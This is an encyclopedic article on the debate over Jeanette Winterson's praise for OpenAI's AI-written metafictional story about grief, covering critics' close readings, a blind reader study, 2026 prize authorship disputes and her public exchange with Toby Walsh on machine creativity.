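# Criticism of Jeanette Winterson's praise for an AI-written short story, and her replies

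## The OpenAI story and what Winterson said about it

In March 2025 the British novelist Jeanette Winterson wrote in The Guardian that a short story generated by an artificial intelligence (AI) program was "beautiful and moving". Other writers and critics disputed the story's quality and the idea that a machine can write literature, and objected to the terms on which companies train and sell such programs. A few answered Winterson by name, but most criticized the story itself or OpenAI, the American company that built the program.

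### The post and the story

On 11 March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted the story on the social network X. Zvi's *They Took MY Job?* reprints the whole post. Altman announced "a new model that is good at creative writing" and said he was not sure how or when OpenAI would release it. His prompt was "Please write a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief." Metafiction is fiction that draws attention to its own making, for instance by letting a narrator discuss the plot. Altman called the story the first piece of AI writing that had "really struck" him and said it "got the vibe of metafiction so right".

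The story is about 1,170 words long and is narrated by an AI. The narrator first admits that it is following instructions, then invents a protagonist in front of the reader. It calls her Mila because, in the texts it was trained on, the name appears alongside poems about snow and recipes for bread. Mila has lost a man named Kai and comes to the AI because someone told her that machines can bring back voices. She gives it his messages and emails and asks what he would say about the marigolds, which he always planted too early. For months it answers in his style. When she asks whether it gets better, the AI replies "It becomes part of your skin", and explains to the reader that it said so because "a hundred thousand voices agreed".

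Then the narrator interrupts the story to say that there is no Mila, no Kai and no marigolds, only a prompt, but continues the plot anyway. Mila visits daily, then weekly, then monthly, then on days when the rain is too loud, and finally stops coming without saying goodbye. Meanwhile, someone has updated the program and removed part of what it knew. The narrator describes missing Mila as "mimicry". Its grief, if it has any, is "not that I feel loss, but that I can never keep it". It finishes by describing how it would end the story properly. The story doesn't reveal whether Kai died or left, or why Mila stopped coming.

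On the Ohio State University podcast Project Narrative, the narrative scholar Stefan Iversen divided the story into three levels: Mila and Kai, the narrator talking to a "you", and the unseen instructor who set the task. He observed that most of the sentences belong to the middle level. The narrator's remarks about itself, which Winterson admired, also belong to that level.

Altman did not name the model, and his post does not mention how many other attempts it had made. When the magazine Every republished Purohit's *Can AI Write Creatively?* (2025) that August, its editors could not tell whether the model was GPT-5, which OpenAI had by then released, or a model the public never saw. The dispute rests on a single sample, chosen by the company selling the product. *Creative Writing Model Attempts Metafictional Literature*, published in Georgetown University's student newspaper, The Hoya, reasonably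 guesses that OpenAI chose this story to provoke the strongest response and that most of the model's stories would be weaker.

### How a large language model produces a story

The program that wrote the story is a large language model, trained on very large amounts of text. During training, the program receives a passage of existing writing and estimates which token (a word or fragment of a word) comes next. After each estimate, the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right token slightly more probable next time. Developers usually then train the model further on selected examples and on ratings of its answers, a stage called fine-tuning. Given a prompt, the finished model calculates how probable each possible next token is, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process, something like 1,500 times for a story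 of this length.

Santiago Cortes, in *Sam Altman's AI Short Story, Reviewed*, wrote that a model turns text into data and organises it on statistical principles, which she thought hardly comparable to how a person reads. The writer in The Hoya pointed out that the texts carry their authors' experiences and emotions, so a model's output can hint at real feeling although no person wrote it. Both descriptions can be true, and Winterson's case relies on the second, more hopeful one.

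The narrator's account of its own workings is partly right. Models do have weights, and Iversen thought "flatten back into probability distributions" was fairly close to a technical description. But the narrator also claims to "search millions of sentences" for a line about marigolds, and a language model does not ordinarily consult its training texts as it writes. Whatever it retains of them is in its weights, including some phrases more or less whole. That may be how the story came to include "a democracy of ghosts", the narrator's name for itself. Sherrer (2025), in *Should AI Write Fiction?*, noted that the phrase occurs in Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pnin* (1957).

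Iversen also noticed that the story's narrator ends its list of instructions with "above all, be original", which Altman's prompt doesn't ask for. Iversen concluded that OpenAI had given the model further instructions that the public cannot see. That is possible, and companies commonly do it, but the mismatch is weak evidence for it because the model could have invented the instruction, as it invented other details in the story.

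### Winterson and "alternative intelligence"

Winterson, whose first novel was *Oranges Are Not the Only Fruit* (1985), had been writing about intelligent machines for years. *Frankissstein* (2019) reworks Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* with sex-robot salesmen and a scientist who is looking for ways to upload the human brain to the cloud. *12 Bytes* (2021) collects twelve essays on AI and how living with it may change people. In it she quotes the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy's forecast that Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, will win the Nobel Prize for Literature in 2050.

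In *12 Bytes*, Winterson also suggests reading the "A" in AI as "alternative" instead of "artificial". *Jeanette Winterson's vision of the future of AI is messianic* (Thomas-Corr, 2021) reports her reason, that "we need alternatives" to war and climate breakdown. While "artificial" describes how people made AI, "alternative" suggests that it may think differently from people and expresses the hope that this difference will do them good.

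Thomas-Corr did not share the hope. She accused Winterson of confusing the AI of the day, which she called a mundane mixture of machine learning and big data, with a general machine intelligence that might never arrive. She wrote this before ChatGPT existed, and "mundane" now seems dated. Keane (2025), in *A Dozen More Bytes*, was friendlier. He admired the book's attack on human arrogance but found it "much too apologetic" about some developments in AI. He also questioned Winterson's habit of calling the tools neutral, because communication media have always reshaped the people who use them.

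Winterson's enthusiasm for AI came with reservations. In an interview with The Irish Times in December 2023, she called AI a highly sophisticated tool and complained that a "small, secretive group of people" controlled it. "I am not afraid of technology: I am afraid of humans," she said. She also expected people to be living alongside "nonbiological life forms" before long, so she seems to have seen AI as both a tool and a possible life form. In February 2025, a month before she praised the OpenAI story, she also signed an appeal on copyright.

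### The argument of her article

Winterson's article came out on 12 March, the day after Altman's post. Her words are quoted here from other publications. In the fullest report, The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing*, she granted that machines do not feel but said they can be "taught what feeling feels like", and she thought readers were getting that in this story. Her article's headline called the whole story beautiful and moving, but she tied its beauty to the story's "understanding of its lack of understanding" and its reflection on its own limits, and hardly at all to Mila's grief.

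Winterson's phrase about understanding can be read in two ways. It could mean that the story presents a speaker who is aware of what it cannot know, which anyone can confirm by reading the text. It could also make the stronger claim that the program itself understands its limits. The story can't prove this, because a model produces "I do not feel this" by the same calculation that would produce "I feel this". Winterson's wording suggests the stronger claim, although her verdict on the story depends only on the first.

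Winterson's verdict rests on her view of what literature is for. In *Can OpenAI do creative writing?*, Ingram quotes her as calling it "a way of seeing". In her view, writers find a language for what they see, and readers can then live beyond what they know at first hand. A narrator unlike any person is therefore an attraction, provided that something is doing the seeing, which her critics would deny.

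She also likened the way models learn to the way people do. "Humans are trained on data too," she wrote in a passage that Sherrer quotes, counting family, friends, education, environment and whatever a person reads or watches as data. She went on, "AI reads us. Now it's time for us to read AI." The comparison is a fair answer to anyone who would disqualify the model merely because it learned from other people's words, but it doesn't address whether those people consented to their words being used.

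Winterson wrote that people will always want to read what other people have to say, but that they will also share the world with "non-biological entities", whether they like it or not. She welcomed the prospect. The American novelist Lincoln Michel, in Counter Craft's *MFA vs. LLM*, quotes her saying that AI's capacity to be "other" is "just what the human race needs". Holloway, in *AI Wrote a Story; People Had Feelings!*, took her to mean that a different kind of intelligence might help people break habits of thought that are leading them to disaster.

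In the article, Winterson praises the OpenAI story and also gives a reason for reading AI writing in general. That reason does not depend on her opinion of the story, so someone who thought the story dreadful could still agree that people ought to study what such programs write.

### The first reactions

Altman's post drew about 2,700 responses, according to Coyne's *Metafiction and melancholy* (2025). The Daily Dot (2025) reported that the story was "getting ripped to shreds online", but only some of the responses were hostile. RealClearBooks' *Can AI Write Books?* (2025) quoted one post on X that called the story "insanely well written" and another that ranked it among "the worst shit I have ever read". These were responses to Altman, so they don't show how readers received Winterson's article.

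Few people are known to have answered Winterson herself. Michel did so at the greatest length. He doubted that she loved the story, since she said so little about its contents, and suggested in Counter Craft that she "loves the idea of loving an AI story". The British novelist Nick Harkaway objected to the term "alternative intelligence". He said it makes the program feel like a consciousness people could have a relationship with, and compared anyone who tried to a bird in love with its own reflection in the window of an empty room. His remarks appear in The Express Tribune's *Will AI conquer literature?* (2025), which misspells his name and credits him with the phrase he was objecting to. The Spectator Australia's *AI will never write good fiction* (2025) disagrees with her more briefly: "Fair dos, Jeanette, but we'll have to disagree on this." The AI researcher Toby Walsh debated the matter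 with her publicly in Sydney on 21 May.

The harshest criticism came from people who, as far as their published remarks show, were not responding to Winterson. The American novelist Dave Eggers called AI writing "pastiche garbage" in an email to The San Francisco Standard. The quoted email does not mention Winterson, though it reads like a reply because news reports set it beside her praise. Kyle Barr of the technology site Gizmodo thought the story would be trash if a human had written it and was "doubly trash" because none had, The Week reported. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, called it "obvious slop" and, when challenged to do better, wrote his own story from the same prompt. The novelist Tracy Chevalier partly blamed Altman, saying that a request for metafiction about AI was bound to produce navel-gazing.

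Others also liked the story. Ingram thought it "pretty good" and Holloway found it moving. Lance Ulanoff, in TechRadar's *ChatGPT just wrote the most beautiful short story*, went further than Winterson and predicted that AI would write thousand-page epics that nobody could tell from George R. R. Martin's. The OpenAI employee who posts as Roon and ran the creative-writing project liked the story for much the same reason as Winterson, because it tried to inhabit the mind of a machine, though he conceded that he was "not an objective party".

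Some writers agreed with only part of what Winterson said. The novelist Kamila Shamsie told The Guardian that by the third sentence she had stopped testing the text and was enjoying it, and then worried about what that meant for her livelihood. David Baddiel, the comedian and author, thought much of the prose was sound without sense but called the idea "genuinely clever", because the AI uses grief to undercut its own pretensions to humanity, a view close to Winterson's own point about limits. Others accepted her call to read AI but not her praise for the story. The newsletter writer Max Read, who thought the story unimaginative, headed his piece "We need more L.L.M. [large language model] criticism". The Irish Times' *OpenAI's short story about grief has critics in floods of tears* (2025) argued that both admirers and detractors were wrong to judge the text as if a literary magazine had published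 it, and that AI-generated stories demand "a new type of literacy".

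## Whether the story was well written

### Michel's close reading

Lincoln Michel complained that nearly everyone who praised or mocked the OpenAI story did so by quoting single lines. In Counter Craft, he tried to read the whole story as he would a student's in a creative writing class. He thought the premise was fine, though hardly original, and that the story had a beginning and an end, which many amateur stories lack. He also thought one passage was nice, in which an update takes away the narrator's memory that selenium "tastes of rubber bands". He conceded that he might not have realized a machine wrote the story. He might have taken the author for an undergraduate who had read a lot of Reddit posts and maybe one David Foster Wallace collection.

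His biggest complaint was that the story doesn't develop its central idea. Good experimental metafiction can do without a plot or a changing character, he argued, but it usually has an "idea arc", in which the central idea deepens or gets more complicated. The narrator of the OpenAI story compares its own condition with human grief early on, then repeats the comparison in new images until the end. It even presents the fact that somebody typed a prompt as "a twist", though it had already admitted this in the opening sentence.

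The only plot development is that Mila visits less often, and Michel noted that the story never explores whether she is bored, has recovered or has sunk further into despair. The chatbot narrator seems untroubled by not knowing the reason and moves on to the farewell scene that "a proper story" would have had. If it did seem troubled, a defender could justify the omission by pointing out that a chatbot would not know why somebody had stopped typing to it.

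Michel also thought the details were random. Marigolds might suggest the Mexican Day of the Dead, Hindu ritual, or greed (through "gold"), but he couldn't see that the story used any of these associations, and he suspected another plant would do just as well. This is a bit too harsh. Kai always planted his marigolds too early, and when Mila warned him about frost he shrugged that "some things don't mind the cold". The story needs a flower that frost kills, and Kai's mistake about marigolds is nearly the only thing we learn about his character. But plenty of other garden plants die in a frost, and most of the story's details contribute less than this one.

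Michel was hardest on the prose. He argued that a metaphor generally makes an abstract idea concrete by giving the reader something to picture, so the picture has to be coherent. Within a few lines, the narrator mentions nails and scaffolding, then cloth that has been cut, dyed and draped, and also a spell. Michel would tell a student to choose between building, tailoring and magic. For contrast, he quoted James Baldwin's story "Sonny's Blues", whose narrator feels a block of ice in his belly after reading of his brother's arrest. Baldwin stays with the ice for several sentences as it melts, hardens and swells.

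Mathew Ingram, who liked the OpenAI story, pointed out that Shakespeare got away with a mixed metaphor in "take arms against a sea of troubles". That metaphor works because nobody can fight a sea, so the mismatch shows how hopeless Hamlet thinks the fight is. The OpenAI story's move from carpentry to tailoring only repeats that the story is a made thing.

Michel says that Winterson quoted only one part of the story, including the sentence that begins "I curled my non-fingers around the idea of mourning". The narrator explains that in the text it learned from, mourning is "filled with oceans and silence and the color blue". Michel doesn't see why a link with oceans would make anyone take hold of an idea, and he objects that the story never mentions mourning, oceans or blue again.

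The sea does come up, though, in Kai's messages to Mila. The "because" also makes some sense for this narrator. A language model learns which words tend to appear near "mourning", and the narrator is admitting that it has nothing else to go on. Winterson may have liked the sentence for that reason, since it fits her phrase about the story's "understanding of its lack of understanding", but according to Michel she didn't explain. The non-fingers are harder to defend. The narrator mentions fingers and denies having them in the same word, which leaves the reader with nothing to picture.

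The most admired line was "Grief, as I've learned, is a delta". Even the English scholar Ezra Feldman, who criticized the story in a Vulture interview, thought the line was good. Michel asked what it meant and could make no sense of it as a river delta. The mathematical meaning, a difference between two values, suited the rest of the sentence better, but he saw nothing to love in being told that grief is a difference. That reading seems better than he allowed, because the narrator consists of numbers and a bereaved person lives with the difference between before and after. Still, some of the line's appeal probably comes from readers who partly think of a river.

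The phrase "a democracy of ghosts" has a clear meaning in the OpenAI story, where the narrator's answer to Mila is a kind of majority vote among people who wrote things down, many of them now dead. David Baddiel nevertheless offered it as an example of sound without sense. It may be the best phrase in the story, but it comes from Nabokov's *Pnin*, whose hero believes dimly in a democracy of ghosts, though not in an autocratic God. Michel added that nobody can say whether the model meant to allude to Nabokov, since in his view it doesn't mean to do anything.

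He based his charge that Winterson "loves the idea of loving an AI story" on this reading. He found one "half-hearted paragraph" about the story's contents in her article and said the rest was about why AI is interesting. He conceded that he might be wrong and that she might have taped the story to the wall above her desk. Nobody can check what she felt. But if he describes her article correctly, it is fair to complain that she called the story beautiful without showing how any sentence in it was, even if she was sincere.

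### What kind of student wrote it

Dave Eggers wrote, in the email that Ingram quotes, that AI can "cut and paste text stolen from the internet" and that the result "would fool only the most gullible". He was wrong about whom this story could fool, since two readers who are not gullible said they might not have spotted it. Michel, who disliked the story, admitted it might have fooled him, and Kamila Shamsie said that if a student on a master's course had handed it in, "I'd never suspect it was AI".

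Max Read gave the story more credit. He called it "technically proficient but ultimately unimaginative", the kind of exercise he would expect from a smart student who reads only fiction for young adults. He called the narrator's remark that its constraints were "humming like a server farm at midnight" clunky and incoherent. Ingram agreed that constraints probably don't hum but found the line evocative anyway. He was less forgiving of the Thursday that "tastes of almost-Friday", and thought his old creative writing teachers would have asked whether a day can taste of anything. He judged that the program had more or less aced the test, though his test was generous because it required experiment and evocative metaphor but not character or development.

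Tracy Chevalier wished that Altman's prompt had asked for "something more outward-looking that engages with the real world". Michel thought the prompt's inward focus was smart, because metafiction about AI leads readers to excuse a robotic voice and to look for ideas instead of the scenes, characters and conversations that he believed language models still struggled with. Chevalier conceded that AI was learning fast. She also told The Guardian, as relayed by The Express Tribune, that she couldn't put into words the human "magic" she found missing, which makes her objection hard to test.

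Baddiel compared the story's phrasing to Bob Dylan's line about the ghost of electricity howling in the bones of a woman's face. He has always thought that line meaningless, though people keep telling him it shows Dylan is a great poet. The comparison helps the story more than he intended, because many readers love Dylan's line. Baddiel objected to the story's sentences but had praised the idea behind it as "genuinely clever".

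Michelle Santiago Cortes objected to the narrator's modesty. She thought the narrator describes its inability to feel so pitifully, and sympathizes so readily with human grief, because it is trying to win sympathy for itself. This challenges Winterson more directly than Michel's list of bad metaphors does. Winterson could concede that all of those metaphors are bad and still admire the way the story reflects on its limits, which she couldn't do if she agreed with Santiago Cortes.

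Shamsie praised the story more warmly than any other novelist except Winterson, but with a qualification. She said she would be excited about a writer "who was still at the relatively early learning stage" and already producing work this good. Michel had imagined the story as the work of an undergraduate, and Read as that of a clever student with narrow tastes. So admirers and detractors roughly agreed that it read like the work of a learner with some skill, but differed over how promising the learner was. Michel doubted that the story would make it past the first readers of unsolicited work at a decent literary magazine.

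### "We could work with it"

Winterson, who is Professor of New Writing at the University of Manchester, defended the story as a teacher. When Toby Walsh told her in their Sydney conversation that her article had completely surprised him, she replied that the story was "very interesting because it had structure", according to the transcript published with UNSW Sydney's *The Art & Science of AI*. She said she sees a lot of terrible writing and would have been quite happy if this had come across her desk, "because we could work with it". She also said she hadn't wanted to do "the usual thing", where everybody pours scorn.

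Winterson told Walsh that ChatGPT was "really banal", "like an endless Spice Girls song", and agreed with him that a sonnet it had written, which he reprints in one of his books, was rubbish. These remarks count against Michel's suspicion that she would love anything a machine produced, since she distinguished between AI texts and thought this story was better.

Winterson and Michel may have been looking at different things, though her point about structure seems to contradict Michel's main complaint. The story does have a frame. It opens with its instructions, keeps interrupting itself and closes by describing its own ending. A teacher used to reading shapeless drafts would notice that. But very little can change within a clear frame, and Winterson did not address in Sydney Michel's complaint that the idea should have changed between the opening and the close.

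She also claimed less than she had in her article. There she called the story "beautiful and moving", which means it had already succeeded, while "We could work with it" describes a draft, a judgment that Shamsie, and perhaps even Michel, could accept. The two claims are compatible, since a rough draft can move its reader, but the second doesn't support the first. When Walsh asked what she would say to ChatGPT to improve its writing, she joked, "I'd say it's a pity you're a machine," and the talk turned to limits in general. The audience didn't learn what she would have changed in the story or kept.

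### Blind comparisons

All of these readers knew before judging the story that AI had written it. Michel thought this distorted opinion in both directions, since some people dismiss anything made by AI and others praise AI writing they would ignore from a human. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a large blind test, which removes this problem.

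The researchers chose 50 celebrated authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They asked writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American postgraduate degree in creative writing, to write excerpts of up to 450 words in those authors' styles, and gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions. In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one by a human and one by an AI, without knowing which was which. They picked the better written excerpt and the one closer to the author's style. The 28 MFA-trained readers, who never judged their own excerpts, and 516 college-educated general readers made 10,920 judgments in total.

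| Readers | AI model | Chose the AI text for quality | Chose the AI text for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Prompted only | 27% | 29% |
| General | Prompted only | 57% | 51% |
| MFA-trained | Fine-tuned on the author | 58% | 74% |
| General | Fine-tuned on the author | 70% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues state their main results as odds ratios, which can make a preference look stronger than it is. If readers choose the AI text with probability *p*, the odds in its favor are *p*/(1 − *p*) and the odds in favor of the human text are (1 − *p*)/*p*. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or (*p*/(1 − *p*))². A modest preference of about 58% therefore becomes an odds ratio of 1.87. The percentages for the prompted models come from applying this formula in reverse to the published ratios (0.13 and 0.16 for MFA-trained readers, 1.82 and 1.06 for general ones).

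With ordinary prompting, the trained readers preferred the human writers by a wide margin and the general readers slightly preferred the AI's prose. Michel had guessed something similar when he wrote that the praise for the OpenAI story might only show "that many people are bad at reading". But the general readers hardly agreed with one another about quality, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The trained readers scored 0.41, which is only moderate, so it isn't surprising that two experienced novelists such as Shamsie and Michel disagreed about the story.

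After fine-tuning, the trained readers preferred the AI text instead, narrowly on quality and clearly on style. Counting both groups of readers together, the fine-tuned model won more than half of its quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors. This seems to be partly because fine-tuning removed clichés and other habits that trained readers had been penalizing. The base models are now long out of date, so nobody can safely claim that expert readers will always prefer human prose when they don't know its source.

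The experiment is weaker evidence about the OpenAI story. Its human writers were told to imitate other writers, which is not how most writers do their best work. The instructions specified the content in detail, so neither side had to think of a story. Michel's main objection doesn't apply to 450-word excerpts, which are too short to need an idea that develops. The results do suggest that clumsy metaphors, which critics of the OpenAI story mentioned more often than any other fault, are among the easier faults to remove by training.

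### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In 2026 the question of whether experts could admire AI-written prose came up outside research experiments, over a prize-winning short story. Nobody has established that AI was involved in writing it. The judges of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, who read entries without the authors' names, chose five regional winners from 7,806 entries in May, and the literary magazine Granta published the winning stories online. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, about a poor farmer who plots to murder his wife. The regional judge, Sharma Taylor, called its language "sublime", according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize*.

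Almost at once, the writer and researcher Nabeel S. Qureshi alleged on X that AI had written the story. He explained why in the New Statesman. The story kept using the pattern "Not X, not Y, but Z". It was full of comparisons that seemed to make sense until he thought about them, such as "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink". Things in it also hummed, and he pointed out that constraints hum in the first paragraph of the OpenAI story. Pangram, an AI-text detector, rated the story "100% AI written".

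Nazir insisted that the story was his own work. He told The Observer that because of health conditions he writes by speech-to-text, "followed by minimal keyboard editing", according to RealClearBooks' *Don't Sleep on Readers* (2026). Arts Lounge NYC's *Creativity Versus Technology* (2026) reports that he told The Atlantic his diabetes was the main influence on his impressionistic style. He said the story drew on his childhood, when he walked to school past rum shops full of cane workers.

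Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), said that the magazine had shown the story to the chatbot Claude and asked whether it was AI-generated. Claude replied that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", though a few passages might have a human core. Rausing wrote that the prize might have gone to "an instance of AI plagiarism", but that "perhaps we never will know", and that the AI's critique might itself be biased. A chatbot's opinion is poor evidence of whether a text is AI-generated, since the chatbot has no record of who wrote it.

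The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, at first relied on its writers' word. Its director-general, Razmi Farook, said in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) that the foundation would not put unpublished fiction through AI checkers without consent, and that it had to work on "the principle of trust" until a reliable tool existed. Qureshi replied that this was not good enough. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reported that Kevin Jared Hosein, the Caribbean winner in 2015, was livid that the foundation was standing by Nazir.

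The foundation then carried out a fuller review, interviewing the regional winners about how they worked and examining drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. On 22 June, Farook announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that the foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". Eight days later Nazir won the overall prize, according to Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026). Granta has stopped publishing the winners.

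Drafts and dated files are better evidence of how someone wrote a story than the sound of its sentences, though they are not conclusive. Pangram's result also deserves some weight, because Pangram never mistook human writing for AI in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues. But the human writers in that experiment had trained in American writing programs, and Pangram might do worse with a Trinidadian poet who dictates. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, argues that such detectors are unreliable and biased against people who speak "non-standard" English. Detectors can also miss AI writing. Pangram recognized only 3% of the texts from fine-tuned models in the experiment.

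Louise Doughty, who chaired the judges, called Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove" an "original, poetic and deeply moving story", which is at least as strong as Winterson's "beautiful and moving". If Qureshi is right that a machine wrote it, a panel of experts praised machine prose without knowing what it was, and Winterson's reaction looks much less eccentric. If the foundation is right that a person wrote it, the puzzling similes and the humming are poor evidence that nobody is behind a text. That would be consistent with Michel's view that much amateur human writing is just as unintentional. Qureshi didn't think Nazir's story was particularly good, and said he knew of no clear example of a wonderful story or poem by an AI.

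A similar dispute followed in the autumn over "The Blue Fighter", which won the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza the $10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing in October. The Atlantic then reported that Pangram had flagged the whole story apart from an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI, and some people on social media asked whether accusers were unfairly targeting Black authors. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that the prize cleared him in November after interviewing him and analyzing the metadata of his drafts. The prize will now require declarations about AI use from the publishers who submit stories and from every shortlisted writer.

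## Whether a machine that has lived nothing can write literature

Some critics would have objected to Winterson's praise even if every metaphor in the OpenAI story had worked, because they think literature comes from somebody who has lived, which a language model hasn't. Further training can remove clichés, as it seems to have done in the blind tests, but it can't give a model a childhood or a bereavement.

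### The empty room and the painting cat

Nick Harkaway granted the story some polish but objected to its "elegant emptiness", according to The Express Tribune. He compared anyone who treats such software as conscious to a bird in love with its reflection in a window, when behind the glass there is only "an empty room with no bird".

The comparison explains why people might recognize themselves in the story, since the model learned to write about grief from people who had grieved. It doesn't prove that the room is empty, and Harkaway himself added "as far as I know". The comparison is also inexact, because the bird sees only itself in the window, whereas a language model draws on what many other people have written. A reader might learn something about those people from the story, which is enough to support Winterson's remark that "AI reads us".

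Lincoln Michel argued in Counter Craft that the story's author is a program with no "background, point of view, or artistic intention". He would rather read a person's account of skinny-dipping at summer camp with a first crush than a model's, even if the model's was somehow better, because the model has never had a crush or felt water. AI fiction reminded him of local news items about a cat whose owner smears paint on its paws and walks it across a canvas, which he thought revealed more about pet ownership than about art.

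Michel rejected the usual answer, that people should judge a work on its own terms, on the grounds that nobody does. People judge a photorealistic painting differently from a photograph, even when the two look the same, because they know how each was made. Winterson can't easily dispute this, because her praise depended on knowing that a machine wrote the story. If a student had written it, the narrator's reflections on being a machine would have been ordinary science fiction.

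Michel's claim about intention needs a qualification, because people did make some choices. Altman wrote the prompt and decided to post the result, and OpenAI trained the model to produce a certain kind of writing. Michel himself says that the AI-generated fantasies politicians post tell us something about the politicians. But as far as anyone knows, no person decided that Mila should stop visiting or that Kai should plant marigolds, and those are the choices Michel looks for in a writer.

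He also said that if machines reach the level of Data, the android in *Star Trek*, he will be "very interested in the art they produce". So he objects to calling the output of present language models literature, but not to the idea that a machine could write it.

The Spectator Australia disagreed with Winterson by name and allowed no such exception, writing that "Art springs from human experiences." Its example was a machine that a Quaker called John Clark built in the 19th century to compose lines of Latin verse. One line, which means "Wicked words at home join wicked crimes", is correct in grammar and metre but has no point. The article says Altman's program does the same on a larger scale, and compares it to cutting up a dictionary and throwing the words on the floor. The comparison is poor because a language model chooses each word based on the words before it, and the story returns to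 Kai's marigolds in a way that scattered words would not.

### "That's fair enough. But it's not right"

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW Sydney, put the objection to Winterson in person on 21 May 2025, at the Sydney Writers' Festival event *The Art and Science of AI* (2025). They agreed about a good deal, according to UNSW Sydney's transcript. When Walsh described an early school of AI research which held that intelligence needs a body in the world, and that there is "no mind in a box", Winterson said she believed that too.

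She then conceded that AI can simulate emotion but "can't feel emotion because it hasn't got a limbic system", the parts of the brain most closely tied to emotion. She added that most people who talk to such a system get drawn in anyway. Walsh answered that people attribute minds to things all the time. He said he can't observe Winterson's consciousness either, but the simplest explanation of her books is that she is conscious, as he is, while the simplest explanation of what a robot does is computer code.

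Winterson replied, "But in some ways so are we," repeating her article's comparison between upbringing and training data. Walsh added millions of years of evolution to the comparison, and she agreed. She then said that something can radically interrupt a person's data, as when a nun falls in love with a gardener. She called this "the great thing about humans", which weakens her comparison. Walsh said that a computer would never fall in love, lose a loved one or have to contemplate its own death. Winterson answered that nobody yet knows whether there are other ways of experiencing "sublime emotions".

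About halfway through, Walsh turned to her article, on which he thought they disagreed "quite fundamentally", and read out a long passage by the Australian musician Nick Cave. Cave wrote it after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, when people kept sending him songs it had produced in his style, so he was discussing a much earlier program and not answering Winterson. He accepted that ChatGPT might in time write a song that seemed, on the surface, indistinguishable from an original, but said it would still be "a kind of burlesque". He wrote that "Songs arise out of suffering" and "Data doesn't suffer", and argued that ChatGPT had endured nothing and had no limitations to transcend.

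Winterson said, "That's fair enough. But it's not right," and the audience laughed. She thought people were obsessed with suffering. People do suffer, she said, so they have to turn it into something, but it doesn't follow that they must suffer to be authentic. She called happy small children who haven't suffered "a beautiful thing", and said that myths from all over the world describe a time before suffering began.

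Walsh then asked, "What great art has come out of non-suffering?" Winterson named none and said that this wasn't her point. She argued that suffering is "all we know now", but not all that people could know. Walsh replied that nobody explains an artist's best period by saying that he was really content. Winterson gave the same answer and added, "It's just a thought."

Walsh's question was less damaging than it sounded. Practically every adult has suffered, including bad poets, so great artists will have suffered whether or not suffering made their art great. A fair test would need an artist who had never suffered, and nobody can produce one. Winterson was entitled to say that the record doesn't show what is possible, but she too has little evidence. The myths don't help much, because people who suffer would probably imagine a world without suffering whether or not one was possible, and she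 admitted that her hope might be "magical thinking".

Winterson's answer was also about art that might exist one day, while Walsh had asked about her praise for an existing story. A listener could agree that suffering may not always be necessary for art and still think that this model had nothing to write about. When she returned to the story, she defended its structure, which doesn't answer Cave's objection.

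Winterson could have given a better reply, which is that although data doesn't suffer, much of it was written by people who did. The narrator of the OpenAI story admits that its words of comfort came from them. She could also have challenged Cave's claim that the program has no limitations, since her article had praised the story for reflecting on its limits. Cave would presumably answer that a limit means nothing to a program that cannot feel it.

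### Lovelace's objection and Turing's answer

Walsh next brought up Ada Lovelace, the mathematician who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. Lovelace wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could only do what people knew how to tell it to do. "She was right then," Winterson said. She pointed out that Alan Turing had returned to the question about a century later, under the heading "Lady Lovelace's Objection" in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". Winterson admired him for taking Lovelace seriously but didn't explain his answer.

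Turing replied that Lovelace had no evidence that machines could originate anything, but that this didn't show no machine ever could. He doubted that anyone could be certain their original work had not grown from a seed that teaching had planted. He also said that machines often surprised him. "She was right then" is close to his first point, and Winterson's comparison between upbringing and training data resembles his second.

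Salman Rushdie still raises this objection. He told Variety that AI "has no capacity for originality" and can only take in information and "produce versions of that", as ThePrint's *Why author Salman Rushdie isn't afraid of AI* reported in July 2026. Turing's point about teaching applies here too, because good writers often produce versions of earlier works, as Winterson did with *Frankenstein* in *Frankissstein*.

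Cave objected partly on the same grounds, calling ChatGPT's songs replication. Lovelace's objection doesn't cover his point about suffering, but Turing discussed something much closer to it elsewhere in the paper. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that nobody can check another person's feelings directly, and that people politely assume everyone else has a mind. Walsh's remark about the simplest explanation is a decent response, since his reason for assuming that Winterson has a mind doesn't apply to a program. Winterson couldn't use Turing's answer, because she had already agreed that AI feels nothing.

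When Walsh asked whether she would collaborate with a large language model, Winterson said "Oh, totally". She said she would get a lot out of it but didn't know what the machine would get. She answered "I don't know" to whether a machine could write poetry, and added that this was more than machines currently managed to say.

### Whether a moving story needs a feeling author

After that concession, Winterson can still call the story moving if a text can move people when its author felt nothing. Kamila Shamsie's reaction suggests that it can. She knew that an AI had written the story and had expected to feel terrified on the day "a story this good came along", but instead she thought about the narrator's lines on grief. Mila moves people in the same way as any other fictional character, and people don't usually find out what an author felt before they respond to a story.

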